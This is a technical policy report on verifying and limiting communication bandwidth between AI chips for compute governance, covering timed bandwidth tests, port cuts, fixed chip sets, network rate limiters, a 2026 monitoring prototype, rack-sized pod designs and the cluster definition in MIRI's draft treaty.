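An operator can demonstrate speed without revealing anything about the route. Suppose it claims that one H100, chip A, can send at least 300 GB/s to another, chip B. The verifier starts a clock and tells A to send B 45 GB of data. B's reply reaches the verifier 0.15 seconds later, which is how long 45 GB takes to send at 300 GB/s.

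rate ≥ 45 GB / 0.15 s = 300 GB/s

Without NVLink, A could send at most 64 GB/s, and the transfer alone would take 0.7 seconds. At the full NVLink speed of 450 GB/s, the transfer takes 0.1 seconds, which leaves 0.05 seconds for B to finish its calculation and for signals to travel to and from the verifier. Such delays make the link look slower than it is, so the verifier can conclude that the chips communicated at 300 GB/s or faster.

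The transfer has to be large. Sending 45 MB would take 0.1 milliseconds over NVLink and 0.7 milliseconds over PCIe, and normal variation in the verifier's network connection could hide the difference. With 45 GB, an ordinary computer clock is precise enough to tell the two links apart.

The calculation is valid only if the data crossed from A to B during the test, and a dishonest prover has several ways to avoid sending it.

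**B might already have the data.** If A expands a short seed into 45 GB by a public method, the operator can send B the seed, and B can produce the same data itself. The verifier also can't give A a file of random numbers the day before, because A could pass it to B overnight, which takes only 45 seconds even at 1 GB/s. A should therefore generate the data only after the clock starts, from a new challenge and a secret key that never leaves A.

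**B might answer after receiving only part of the data.** A 64 GB/s path delivers 9.6 GB in 0.15 seconds, about a fifth of the total. If the reply depended only on the first few gigabytes, the slow path would pass the test. B should instead calculate a digest, a short code that depends on every byte.

A has all the data, so it could calculate an ordinary digest and send B only those few bytes to sign. To prevent this, B must use its own secret key throughout the calculation of the digest. A doesn't have the key, so B needs the data to calculate the digest itself.

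If the operator could copy both keys into a single chip, that chip could generate both the data and the reply without sending anything. The keys must therefore be impossible to extract, which is hard to establish when the prover or its allies may have made the chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

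If the verifier shares both keys, it can repeat the whole calculation later and compare the digests. B has to work faster, but the time limit seems realistic. An H100 reads its memory at about 3 TB/s, so reading 45 GB takes about 15 milliseconds. By Petrie and Aarne's rough figure of 75 operations per byte, encrypting and authenticating that much data would take under 2 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. Actual software would be slower, though B can start on the first data while the rest is still arriving. Protected hardware that can handle keys at NVLink speed is a harder requirement to meet.

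A relay between A and B does not invalidate the result, because the claim concerns speed by any route. Since an H100 cannot send more than 64 GB/s through its other ports, most of the data must have left through NVLink, but the verifier cannot tell whether it went through a direct cable or a switch. The test covers only one direction and a fraction of a second, so claims about both directions or sustained speed need further tests.

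### Many chips at once

Pairs of chips that pass the test one at a time may not pass it together. Suppose eight chips in one room each have a partner in another room, and a single 50 GB/s uplink joins the rooms. Each pair tested alone reaches 50 GB/s, and these results add up to 400 GB/s. When all eight pairs send data at once, each gets 6.25 GB/s, and a 5 GB transfer that took 0.1 seconds takes 0.8 seconds.

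To establish how fast the two rooms can exchange data, the verifier has to test all the pairs at the same time. The sum of the measured rates is then a lower bound on the total bandwidth between the rooms. This is straightforward if the verifier knows where the bottleneck may be. If not, the verifier has to consider every way of dividing the chips. There are 6,435 ways to divide 16 chips into two groups of eight, and far more for a real cluster.

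The verifier can notice a serious bottleneck without trying them all. If it pairs the 16 chips at random and has every chip send to its partner, an average of 4.3 of the eight pairs will connect the two rooms. Those pairs would share the uplink and get about 12 GB/s each, much less than the pairs within a room if those have fast links. The operator should learn the pairing only when the test begins, or it could rearrange the cables to match.

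### Why no test can prove a ceiling

Now suppose the operator claims that A cannot send data to B faster than 64 GB/s. The same test takes 0.7 seconds, as it should if the claim is true. But the operator could get the same result over a 450 GB/s link by adding pauses, so the verifier learns only that the chips can exchange data at 64 GB/s or more. Repeating the test or running it unannounced does not help, because the operator controls the speed every time.

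Petrie and Aarne's session keys cannot solve this either. They limit who can read the data, but two approved partners can exchange as much as their links allow.

A ceiling on communication speed has to come from a cut, meaning a boundary drawn around one or more chips. If the verifier controls every port through which data can leave, the total bandwidth of those ports limits what the group can send, so the verifier doesn't need to know how the chips inside are wired. A single H100's ports add up to 514 GB/s, and no arrangement of cables and relays can exceed that. The verifier can get a lower ceiling by drawing the cut around a pod. Eight H100s in a sealed box with one 1 GB/s connection can exchange at most 1 GB/s in each direction with the outside, even if they communicate at 450 GB/s inside.

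The weak point in proving a maximum speed is the list of ports. If the verifier overlooks a 50 GB/s network card in the box, the true ceiling is 51 GB/s rather than 1 GB/s. An overlooked port doesn't invalidate a prover's claim of a minimum speed, because it could only let the chips communicate faster than the test showed.

Servers have openings besides those their operators use for training. Petrie and Aarne mention that each tray of NVIDIA's NVL72 rack has eight slots for PCIe drives, some of which may be free. If each slot provides a quarter of a full-width PCIe 5.0 port, as is common for drives, all eight together could carry 128 GB/s in each direction. Cooling also requires openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metallised foam that blocks a direct line into the box, which would also make it harder to push a thin optical fibre through.

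Cankaya and colleagues would monitor the boundary of a whole data centre, with a device on every wire that carries information in or out. Each device would record a digest of all the data for later checks. Optical splitters let the prover see exactly what the verifier receives, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. But they assume that physical monitoring forces all traffic through these devices, and they don't address how to find hidden transmitters.

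Counting the bytes on a known wire can miss some of the data sent. Cankaya and colleagues point out that light in a fibre can carry extra information in its polarisation or phase, and that a sender can hide data in the timing of packets or in unused bytes of their headers. Their device therefore retransmits the traffic with new timing and rewritten headers. If the ceiling is many gigabytes per second, the data hidden in timing or headers is probably too little to matter, but a second signal in the same fibre could be as fast as the first.

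Recording the traffic at a complete cut shows how much data crossed it. To show that more could not have crossed, the verifier also needs a limit on the speed of each port or cable. Scher and Thiergart would rely on random inspections, security cameras and supply-chain monitoring to prevent anyone from passing off a fast cable as an approved slow one. The devices that could enforce such a limit also have weaknesses.

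People may reveal violations that equipment misses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six largely independent ways to check an agreement, including whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. How useful whistleblowers and interviews are depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A secret data centre needs hundreds of workers, but two or three technicians could install one hidden fibre, so these two methods are probably less useful for checking a list of ports than for finding a secret data centre.

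### Matching the claim to the purpose

Petrie and colleagues give two reasons why an operator might want to prove how its chips are connected, and they call for opposite evidence.

A data centre operator may want to show that all the chips it bought are still networked together and that it has sent none to another site. The operator benefits if the chips appear fast and well connected, so it has no reason to slow down a test. A timed exchange among all the chips at once, with replies that depend on each chip's key, would be good evidence that they can work together.

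The verifier should also set a short time limit for small messages, because high bandwidth alone would not show that the chips are all in the same building. A company can lease fast fibre between cities. A reply within 20 microseconds places a chip within about 2 km of the device that sent the challenge. In DeepSeek's network, a short message took up to 3.7 microseconds each way, which would leave a chip about 12 of the 20 microseconds to calculate its answer. Repeating the test without notice would make it harder to bring chips back just for the test.

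Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, suggest giving the whole data centre a calculation that only a large number of chips in one place could finish in time. The time limit would have to be tight, because if an operator has diverted 1,000 of 10,000 chips, the remaining 9,000 need only 11% longer for the same work. An operator who persuaded the verifier to accept a generous limit could hide the loss. Reuel and colleagues also mention physical inspection and chips that confirm each other's identities. They regard verifying chip location as an open problem.

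In the other case, an operator wants to show that it has only small clusters with little bandwidth to the outside, perhaps to be excused from more detailed checks. This operator benefits from appearing slow, so a timed test would be worthless. Petrie and colleagues say that a verifier would have to confirm that the cluster's maximum outgoing bandwidth is too small for it to be a useful part of a larger cluster. Confirming such an upper limit requires a complete cut.

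For the details of both cases, Petrie and colleagues refer to the method of forming encrypted clusters described above. The method identifies the chips and their partners, so it suits the operator willing to disclose its connections. For the small cluster, it works only if all data must pass through the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne's strongest design meets this condition by putting the guarantee processor on the only route into the chip. Data could bypass their easier option, a modified network card, by leaving through NVLink or another PCIe device, so an enclosure would have to keep those routes inside the cut.

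The table sets out the evidence for each claim and what it leaves open.

| Claim | Evidence | What the verifier must trust | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct link exists | Inspection of the cable, followed by sealing | The inspector and the enclosure | How much data the link carries |
| No direct link exists | Inspection of every port, followed by sealing | The inspector, the enclosure and a complete list of ports | Whether the chips communicate through relays |
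| The chips can exchange at least B | A timed exchange of unpredictable data, with a reply that depends on all of it and on the chip's key | Keys that nobody can copy, and the verifier's own clock | The route, and whether the chips can go faster |
| The chips cannot exchange more than B | Control of every port in a cut between them | A complete list of ports, their maximum speeds and protection against tampering | How fast chips on the same side of the cut communicate |

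## Can a limit on communication between chips be built and checked?

A limit on communication is credible only if somebody controls every port that connects a group of chips to anything outside it. Designers have drawn the boundary around as little as a single chip and as much as a whole rack. Some designs control which chips may exchange data, and others control how fast they may do so.

### Fixed sets

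The simplest approach is to sell chips in groups that can't grow. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed this in January 2024 and called such a group a fixed set. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a fixed set as a small set of tightly networked chips that an operator cannot easily network with others. The policy proposal *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets among the ways to make an exported chip less useful in restricted regions or for prohibited purposes.

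A manufacturer could build a fixed set in three steps:

1. It records a public key for each chip in the group and stores the full list in every chip.
2. It designs the fast ports to carry data only after the chip at the other end has proved that it is on the list.
3. It leaves the group one slow connection to the outside, for loading models and answering users.

The list of partners would not limit communication much by itself. If it applied only to NVLink, eight H100s could still send 400 GB/s outside the group through their network cards. The slow outside connection separates the group from other groups, so a fixed list works only if it includes a capability limit on that connection. The list makes that limit easier to check, because the fast ports then lead only to chips inside the group.

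A fixed set also doesn't restrict training within the group, and even a single rack can now do a lot of training. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, Lucid Computing's design for verifying how data centres use their chips, assumes that a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs performs 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in training. At that rate, one rack would take about four and a half months to do as much calculation as DeepSeek-V3's training required. DeepSeek's own GPUs reached only about half the efficiency that Lucid Computing assumes, so about nine months may be more realistic. The rack's 13.5 TB of fast memory would just hold a model of DeepSeek-V3's size at 16 bytes per parameter. A government that wants to prevent the training of such models would need smaller sets, which would also be worse at serving large models.

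Broken chips are a practical problem, especially in large sets. If 5% of chips failed each year, a set of eight would have a 66% chance of getting through the year intact, but a set of 72 would have only a 2.5% chance and would lose three or four chips on average. The set shrinks if broken chips can't be replaced, but a replacement procedure is a possible way around the limit. The manufacturer has to cancel the broken chip's key and add the new chip's key to the list in all 71 others, and an attacker who could imitate that update could add chips at will. An operator might also report a working chip as broken and keep it, so an inspector would need to collect or destroy the old chip.

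### Adjustable caps and encrypted links

Fixed sets are inflexible because the manufacturer decides their size before the sale. The adjustable cap that O'Gara and colleagues discuss would let an authority change the permitted number of connected chips, or their total bandwidth, while the chips are in use. The authority would send each chip a signed message with the new limit, and the chip would close any connections that exceed it.

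A cap on the number of partners per chip is close to a wiring rule, and it does not limit the size of a cluster. In ring all-reduce, each worker exchanges data with only two neighbours. Ten thousand chips with two permitted partners each could form one ring and train a model by data parallelism, if each chip could hold a copy of it. The cap would have to apply to the whole cluster to prevent this, but each device can identify only the devices attached to it.

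An outside authority could supply the overall view. In the encrypted clusters described earlier, an authority that approves every connection can trace the declared links and count the chips they connect. It can then withhold the keys for any connection that would make a cluster too large. It must also detect any chip that belongs to two clusters, because that chip could decrypt data from one and re-encrypt it for the other.

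Encryption controls which chips can use the data, but not how the chips are wired or how fast they communicate. A designer could combine it with a bandwidth cap so that a chip communicates at full speed with approved partners and slowly with all others. Without a list of approved partners, a cap on each chip's total bandwidth would slow legitimate traffic inside the pod as much as traffic leaving it.

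Petrie and Aarne propose a design, Interlock, that gives their guarantee processor direct access to the accelerator's data path, which would be a good place to count bytes and hold them back. Interlock would take longer to deploy than a change to existing network equipment because it requires new hardware. The earlier *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposed open-source mechanisms that even states could not tamper with, but Petrie and Aarne's doubts about today's enclosures suggest that nobody has reached this goal yet.

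### Rate limits in network equipment

Switches and network cards can already limit data rates. A common method, called a token bucket, gives a connection an allowance that grows by R bytes per second up to a maximum of M bytes. The device forwards data only while some allowance remains. In any period of t seconds, the connection can therefore carry no more than

data ≤ M + R × t

With R at 1 MB/s and M at 60 MB, at most 3.66 GB can pass in an hour. A larger M allows bigger bursts but barely changes the total over a day. Burst size matters little to training methods that spread their traffic evenly, but more to basic DiLoCo, in which the chips wait while a large block of data moves.

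Covering every connection is harder. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a guide to clusters of GB200 racks, lists five networks: NVLink, one for computing, one for storage and two for management. Four separate physical systems carry them. According to the parts list in NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, each tray of four GPUs in a GB300 rack has four network cards for the computing network. It also has one data processing unit (DPU), a programmable network card with its own processors, for storage and management traffic.

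A limiter on the DPU alone would not cover the computing network, through which the 72 GPUs of a GB300 rack can together send 7,200 GB/s in one direction. If the rack is to be a pod, its operator could disconnect the computing network's cards, since NVLink already joins the GPUs inside. An inspector can check an empty socket more easily than a switch's settings. The limiter would then have to cover only the storage and management networks.

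A limiter's position in a network also affects what it can control. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that data between machines may never reach the upper levels of a network. If two racks share a switch, that switch can pass traffic directly between them, and a device higher up will not detect it. A limiter for pods must therefore sit below the first switch that two pods share.

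Even inside one rack, no single switch chip handles all of a GPU's traffic. Each GB200 GPU has 18 NVLink connections, each to a different switch chip, so if the GPU spreads its traffic evenly, one chip can count only about an eighteenth of it. To enforce a limit on the total, the switch chips would have to share their counts or each apply an eighteenth of the limit. The second option would penalise an operator whose traffic was uneven. A limit at the rack's outer boundary avoids this problem because it doesn't require measuring the traffic between the GPUs inside.

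### Fast enough for text, too slow for gradients

Scher and Thiergart proposed pods of about a hundred chips for an agreement that would let companies run models but not train new ones. A pod can hold a large model and serve it. Two pods that run copies of the same model need no data from each other, because each answers its own requests, but in training the copies have to combine their gradients. Scher and Thiergart therefore wanted each pod's outside connections to be fast enough for text but slow enough to make training across pods about 100 times slower, so that a three-month run would take 25 years.

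If the chips can calculate while they exchange data, the slowdown is

slowdown = rate needed at full speed / rate allowed

Sarbakysh and Moskvin give a rough example of the gap between training and serving traffic, based on DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. With 16-bit gradients and ten seconds per training step, each copy of the model has to send and receive about 270 GB/s in total. When the model serves users, a pod of 72 GPUs produces at most about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At two bytes per token, that is 1.4 MB/s for the whole pod, nearly 200,000 times less than the training traffic.

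This gap shrinks when the copies synchronise rarely. The table extends the example to the low-communication methods described earlier. All rates count both directions.

| Training method | Rate needed at full speed | Limit for a 100-fold slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronise every step, 16-bit values | 270 GB/s | 2.7 GB/s |
| Synchronise every 500 steps, 16-bit values | 540 MB/s | 5.4 MB/s |
| Synchronise every 500 steps, 4-bit values | 130 MB/s | 1.3 MB/s |

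To slow ordinary training, a regulator could choose almost any limit between 1.4 MB/s and 2.7 GB/s. To slow the method in the table that needs the least communication, the limit would have to be slightly below what the pod needs for text alone. The estimates suggest that a 100-fold slowdown leaves little or no room for images, or for the headers and encryption that real traffic needs, so a regulator might have to accept a smaller slowdown. But the estimates are too rough to show that no workable limit exists, and a real pod may produce fewer tokens than they assume.

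### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two rented servers, each with two A100 GPUs. An Ethernet link between the servers could carry up to 12.5 GB/s in each direction. The GPUs inside each server communicated over PCIe, without NVLink, at about 32 GB/s in each direction.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin wrote a small program that read the network counters on each server, including the bytes and packets sent and received. A central database collected the readings every 15 seconds, and a separate program raised an alarm if they crossed a threshold. They estimate that an engineering team could deploy such a system in a couple of person-weeks.

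The prohibited workloads were further training of the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 8B and of a smaller mixture-of-experts model. Both used a form of data parallelism that also splits the parameters among all four GPUs, so both parameters and gradients had to cross between the servers. The permitted workloads generated text with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, images with Stable Diffusion XL, and five-second videos with Wan 2.2.

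| Workload | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo training | Mostly none, with peaks of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Text generation | About 10 kB/s on average |

Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 MB/s between servers, with a second alarm if more than 2 GB crossed in an hour. Video generation also stayed below 1 MB/s, because the GPUs calculate for a long time between transfers.

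The text figure comes from a light load, with one request every two seconds and answers of about 500 words. Text would probably stay below the limit on a busier server of this size, but images might not. Image traffic peaked at 700 kB/s, also with one request every two seconds, so doubling the requests could push it over the limit. Traffic at 700 kB/s for a full hour would total 2.5 GB and set off the hourly alarm. A usable limit has to grow with the number of chips and depend on what they produce.

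The text model also fitted on a single server, so its GPUs did not have to exchange intermediate results across the monitored link. Companies often spread large models over many servers, and the same 1 MB/s limit between those servers would make the models unusable. The limit therefore has to apply to traffic into and out of the whole group of servers that runs one copy of a model.

#### DiLoCo under the limit

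Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried to evade their own monitor by training Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, synchronising the two servers every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor still detected the run, because traffic peaked far above 1 MB/s at each synchronisation.

An operator who knew about the alarm could send the data more slowly. At 1 MB/s, the DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take about 28 hours to send. The ordinary run moved its 10 TB in about an hour to an hour and a half, at 2 to 3 GB/s. A hard limit of 1 MB/s would have made the DiLoCo run take roughly 20 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, a severe slowdown but well short of 100 times.

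The test used a basic version of DiLoCo without strong compression. At two bytes per parameter, one update of an 8-billion-parameter model is 16 GB and takes more than four hours to send at 1 MB/s. Covenant-72B's compression would shrink it to about 0.22 GB, which takes less than four minutes. An operator could send up to nine such updates an hour, each at just under 1 MB/s, without triggering either alarm. Covenant-72B's participants synchronised every 30 steps, and the same compression might reduce quality more at intervals of 500 steps. Even so, the experiment shows only that a monitor can detect an unsophisticated attempt.

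#### Other gaps in the prototype

An operator who otherwise follows the rules would still exceed the limit when loading a model. The 70-billion-parameter text model takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so loading it at 1 MB/s would take 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest averaging traffic over a longer period, allowing occasional bursts, or first sending the model to a server that the verifier trusts. Allowing occasional bursts would be risky because DiLoCo also communicates in occasional bursts. The exception could cover only incoming data, since loading a model is a one-way transfer and DiLoCo must also send updates out.

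Even a one-way exception would allow reinforcement learning. New versions of the model would come in and text would go out, producing byte counts much like those of a company updating its product and serving customers. Without any exception, a limit of 1 MB/s would hinder reinforcement learning considerably, because a new copy of a 32-billion-parameter model would take almost 18 hours to arrive, compared with the 50 minutes available in the earlier example. A trusted server that checked whether each new model was approved would be a better safeguard than a rule about bursts.

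Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of parameters. If a developer trained 70 million parameters for a model of 70 billion, an update at 16 bits per parameter would be 140 MB and take just over two minutes to send at 1 MB/s. LoRA is mostly used to adapt existing models, so a rule against training new large models might allow it, but a rule against making existing models more capable would have to cover it.

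The weakest part of the prototype is its source of data. The monitor was software on the operator's own servers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". It also covered only the main Ethernet card and PCIe, so it would have missed traffic through another network card or a management port. Under their protocol, the operator has to attest that the monitor covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered the readings. Special security hardware could help show that the readings are unaltered, but somebody would still have to inspect the ports to check that every link is covered.

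An alarm also differs from an enforced limit in that it responds to traffic without reducing what the link between the servers can carry, which is still 12.5 GB/s each way. An operator who decided to abandon an agreement could start training at once, and the verifier would learn of it only after it had begun. With slow equipment in a sealed enclosure, the operator would first have to break the seal and rebuild the network, which would give other parties more time to respond.

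Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that their experiment, which used four GPUs and small models, provides little evidence about production clusters. It supports their main assumption, that generating text, images and video needs far less communication between copies of a model than ordinary training does. It is much weaker evidence that a limit would stop a determined developer.

### Moving the measurement into hardware

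The engineering firm Amodo Design worked on a hardware limiter at about the same time. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the firm's 2026 prototype uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of a whole server tray. A DPU is a better place for a limit than the operator's software because it can hold data back regardless of which programs run on the GPUs. The verifier still has to control the DPU's software and make sure that no data bypasses the DPU.

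Amodo Design has also tested devices that record traffic instead of limiting it, by calculating digests of everything that crosses a link. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests at 400 Gbit/s, or 50 GB/s in one direction:

- A server with a 32-core processor kept up when the data came in packets of 1,500 bytes or more, with two of the digest methods tested. With the smallest packets, of 64 bytes, no method kept up.
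- The encryption circuits of a BlueField-3 DPU levelled off at 162 Gbit/s. The DPU had to write every packet back to its memory along with the digest, so memory speed became the bottleneck.
- The DPU's 16 general-purpose cores were also too slow for 400 Gbit/s with every method.

Recording at full speed would therefore take something like a full server on every link, which Amodo Design considers a significant amount of extra space. A bandwidth limit would make recording much easier. If the connection out of a pod carries only 1 Gbit/s, the DPU that was too slow for a full link would be 160 times as fast as necessary. A verifier could use the same kind of card both to limit a pod's traffic and to record it.

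The recording device designed by Cankaya and colleagues doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A verifier can use the record to detect things a byte counter would miss, such as a model update sent in place of users' questions. But the verifier must then repeat some of the calculations, which requires either access to the models or a secure facility where both sides trust the equipment.

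### Pods the size of a rack

Lucid Computing's design avoids this by not examining the content of the traffic. Each pod is a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs with a limit of 125 MB/s in each direction, averaged over a minute. That is 1.7 MB/s per GPU, compared with 0.5 MB/s in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's proposal.

The company derived the limit from the most user traffic a rack could handle. A rack can read about 450,000 tokens per second, which is 1.8 MB/s of text at four bytes per token, or up to 6 MB/s with headers and encryption. Requests with many images could raise the total to 30–60 MB/s. The proposed limit is at least twice that total.

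The second element is a router that sends each incoming request to a random pod. It is a defence against pipeline parallelism, in which each pod's results must reach a pod that holds the next layers. If only one pod in 16 holds the right layers, a message needs 16 attempts on average to reach one. Lucid Computing estimates the effect as

slowdown ≥ τ × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β)

Here τ is the number of tokens per second a pod could process without the limit, S is the number of parts the model is split into, b is the number of bytes per token that pass between parts, f is the fraction of pods that hold the right part, and β is the limit in bytes per second.

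The company's main example is a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size of the model the pods are meant to serve. Training it requires 480 TB of memory, so at least 16 racks have to share each copy. With τ at 12,000, b at 8 kB after fourfold compression and f at 1/16, training would take about 370 times as long, or about 1,500 times as long without compression.

These figures depend on random routing. If the operator could choose which pods each router serves, it could put all the pods with the same layers behind one router, and every message would arrive where it was needed. The slowdown might then be as low as 25-fold. Lucid Computing proposes that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. After each reshuffle, an operator would need 30 to 70 hours to move the layers back into a useful arrangement over the slow connections.

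The calculations come from an AI research tool. Lucid Computing has not yet built the system but plans to have other people attack a first version. The design would also place heavy demands on honest operators, because software inside a pod could not browse the web or run other tools, and users' conversations could not stay on one pod, so each request would have to include the whole conversation so far. Inspectors would check the servers for undeclared network parts, especially radio transmitters. The operator and the verifier could each install their own limiter on the same cable. The lower limit would then apply, and neither would have to trust the other's device.

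The estimated slowdown applies only to models too large to train in one pod. A rack has enough fast memory to train a model with about 840 billion parameters at 16 bytes each. Several racks could each train a full copy and synchronise by DiLoCo. Random routing would hinder this little, because every rack needs the same merged update. Suppose each rack processes a million tokens per step and synchronises every 500 steps with 4-bit values. Each rack would need about 96 MB/s in each direction, by the formula given earlier for data parallelism, and this is below the limit. Lucid Computing claims that its limit and router would still prevent efficient training across pods for models of this size. That claim appears to be wrong for a model that uses all its parameters for every token, although DiLoCo would reduce the model's quality somewhat.

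Mixture-of-experts models do less calculation for the same number of parameters, so the racks must exchange updates more often. With DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 18 parameters stored for each one used, the racks would need about 1.7 GB/s and training would take 14 times as long. Under a limit of 10 MB/s, which Lucid Computing's figures suggest is enough for a pod that handles only text, training would take about 170 times as long for such a model and 10 times as long for one that uses all its parameters. Pods that handle images could not operate under that limit.

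## How should a rule state the quantity it governs?

Even if engineers can build a limit and inspectors can check it, someone still has to word it. Two wordings with the same aim can apply quite differently to the same machines.

### Five wordings and five cases

A rule on connected chips could apply when one of these statements is true:

- A direct link joins two chips.
- The total bandwidth of a chip's ports exceeds X.
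- Two groups of chips can exchange data faster than X.
- The traffic measured between two groups exceeds X.
- An operator uses the chips together.

Suppose a government wants to register chips that could train a large model together or that already help to train one. The table tests the wordings on five cases:

- Switched rack: 72 GPUs, connected through switches, train a model.
- Two pods: each has 1,024 H800s and serves its own customers, but a 400 Gbit/s Ethernet cable joins them. The question is whether they count as one cluster.
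- PCIe-only server: eight GPUs without NVLink share the layers of a finished model and answer users.
- Small sites: a hundred sites with eight H100s each train one model over 100 Mbit/s internet connections.
- Text generators: servers of cheap GPUs without NVLink, in many different places, write attempts for a reinforcement learning run elsewhere.

The rule should cover all of them except the PCIe-only server, which has too few chips to train a large model. For port bandwidth, X is the 2022 US threshold of 600 GB/s, adding both directions together. For achievable bandwidth and traffic, X is 25 Gbit/s in one direction.

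| Case | Direct link | Port bandwidth | Achievable bandwidth | Measured traffic | Used together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched rack | Wrongly missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Two pods | Wrongly missed | Wrongly missed | Caught | Wrongly missed | Wrongly missed |
| PCIe-only server | Rightly left out | Rightly left out | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught |
| Small sites | Wrongly missed | Caught | Wrongly missed | Wrongly missed | Caught |
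| Text generators | Wrongly missed | Wrongly missed | Wrongly missed | Wrongly missed | Caught |

The direct-link wording covers none of the four cases that matter, because none of these machines has a cable running from one GPU to another. Naming NVLink instead would cover the rack but not the Ethernet cable between the pods.

The port wording misses the pods because an H800 has only 528 GB/s of bandwidth. It covers the small sites, but only because it covers every H100, including one used on its own in a laboratory.

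Only a rule based on achievable bandwidth treats the pods as one potential cluster. But it also wrongly includes the PCIe-only server, since two halves of one server can easily exchange more than 25 Gbit/s. Counting only the speed between servers would help. In a guide to Lenovo servers with GPUs that lack NVLink, Cisco recommends network cards with at least 200 Gbit/s per GPU for training but treats them as optional for running finished models. A buyer who leaves them out would then be outside the rule.

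Another disadvantage of a traffic threshold is that the pods stay unregistered until they start training. The used-together wording has the same problem, and officials can apply it only if they know what the operator is doing.

According to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralised training, connections within a cluster can exceed 200 Gbit/s, while those between distant sites can drop to hundreds of Mbit/s. A threshold of 25 Gbit/s therefore distinguishes machines built as a cluster from other machines, but it does not show whether chips can train together.

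### The cluster definition in MIRI's draft treaty

The 25 Gbit/s figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Governments would have to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it.

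A cluster is covered if its total computing capacity exceeds that of 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically co-located.
- The bandwidth between separate servers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

The size threshold excludes the PCIe-only server. Scher and colleagues chose it to fit the limits on training. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Those 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the threshold by accident.

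Co-location is the easiest condition to check, because an inspector only has to count the chips in a building. One of the treaty's examples is three servers in the same building with eight H100s each, whether or not a cable joins them, so an operator can't escape the rule by unplugging the network before a visit. But the condition also covers three servers that belong to unrelated tenants of a shared data centre. The treaty also doesn't specify how close together chips have to be, so it is unclear whether two neighbouring buildings would count.

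The bandwidth condition extends the definition to chips in different buildings. It adds up the bandwidth of all the links, so an operator gains nothing by splitting the traffic among several slower cables. The text is less clear about which links the sum includes. For example, 300 small sites with 100 Mbit/s connections are far below the limit if the sum covers only the links between two servers, but exceed it, with 30 Gbit/s, if the sum covers the whole group. Scher and colleagues compare the threshold with the speed of ordinary internet connections, which suggests that they meant only the links between two servers.

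Co-location covers the rack, the bandwidth condition covers the pods, and joint use covers the remaining cases at any connection speed. In theory, joint use brings in both the small sites and the text generators. Because "or" joins the conditions, an inspector needs to establish only one of them, and the definition gives the right answer in all five cases.

However, the wording defines a covered cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the size threshold. Read literally, this definition covers 17 H100s in 17 countries, and the three conditions have no effect. This is probably a drafting mistake, since another article allows smaller stocks of chips to go unmonitored as long as nobody combines or networks them into a covered cluster.

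The treaty also uses wiring and bandwidth for other purposes. Each government must keep a register of covered clusters that lists the chips' interconnects, and update it at least every 90 days. The treaty's technical body may also restrict bandwidth and delay between chips to distinguish permitted use of models from prohibited training, but the draft gives no number for that restriction.

### The gap and the memory criterion

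In April 2026, MIRI described a weakness in its own definition. A developer could spread thousands of GPUs across sites that are each below the size threshold and connect them through the ordinary internet. The joint-use condition already prohibited this, but an inspector who found one site would have trouble proving that it worked with others if the operator denied it.

The treaty also forbids splitting clusters to evade registration, but that ban requires proof of intent. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* refers to this practice as "parallel compute structuring" and calls for better ways to detect it. The term resembles "structuring" in banking, which means dividing a large payment into smaller ones to avoid a reporting threshold.

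*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), which covers MIRI's research on this gap, simulates a developer with sites at or below the size threshold, 100 Mbit/s connections and up to two years to train. By its estimates, $1.6 million of hardware could exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Reaching 10²⁶, the threshold in a California AI transparency law, would take $3.8 billion, and the resulting model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently at a single site with a fifth of the computation.

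The larger estimates are uncertain because Rahman based the simulation on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of a model, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. The smaller estimates are more plausible because Covenant-72B was already trained over the internet with about half of 10²⁴ operations.

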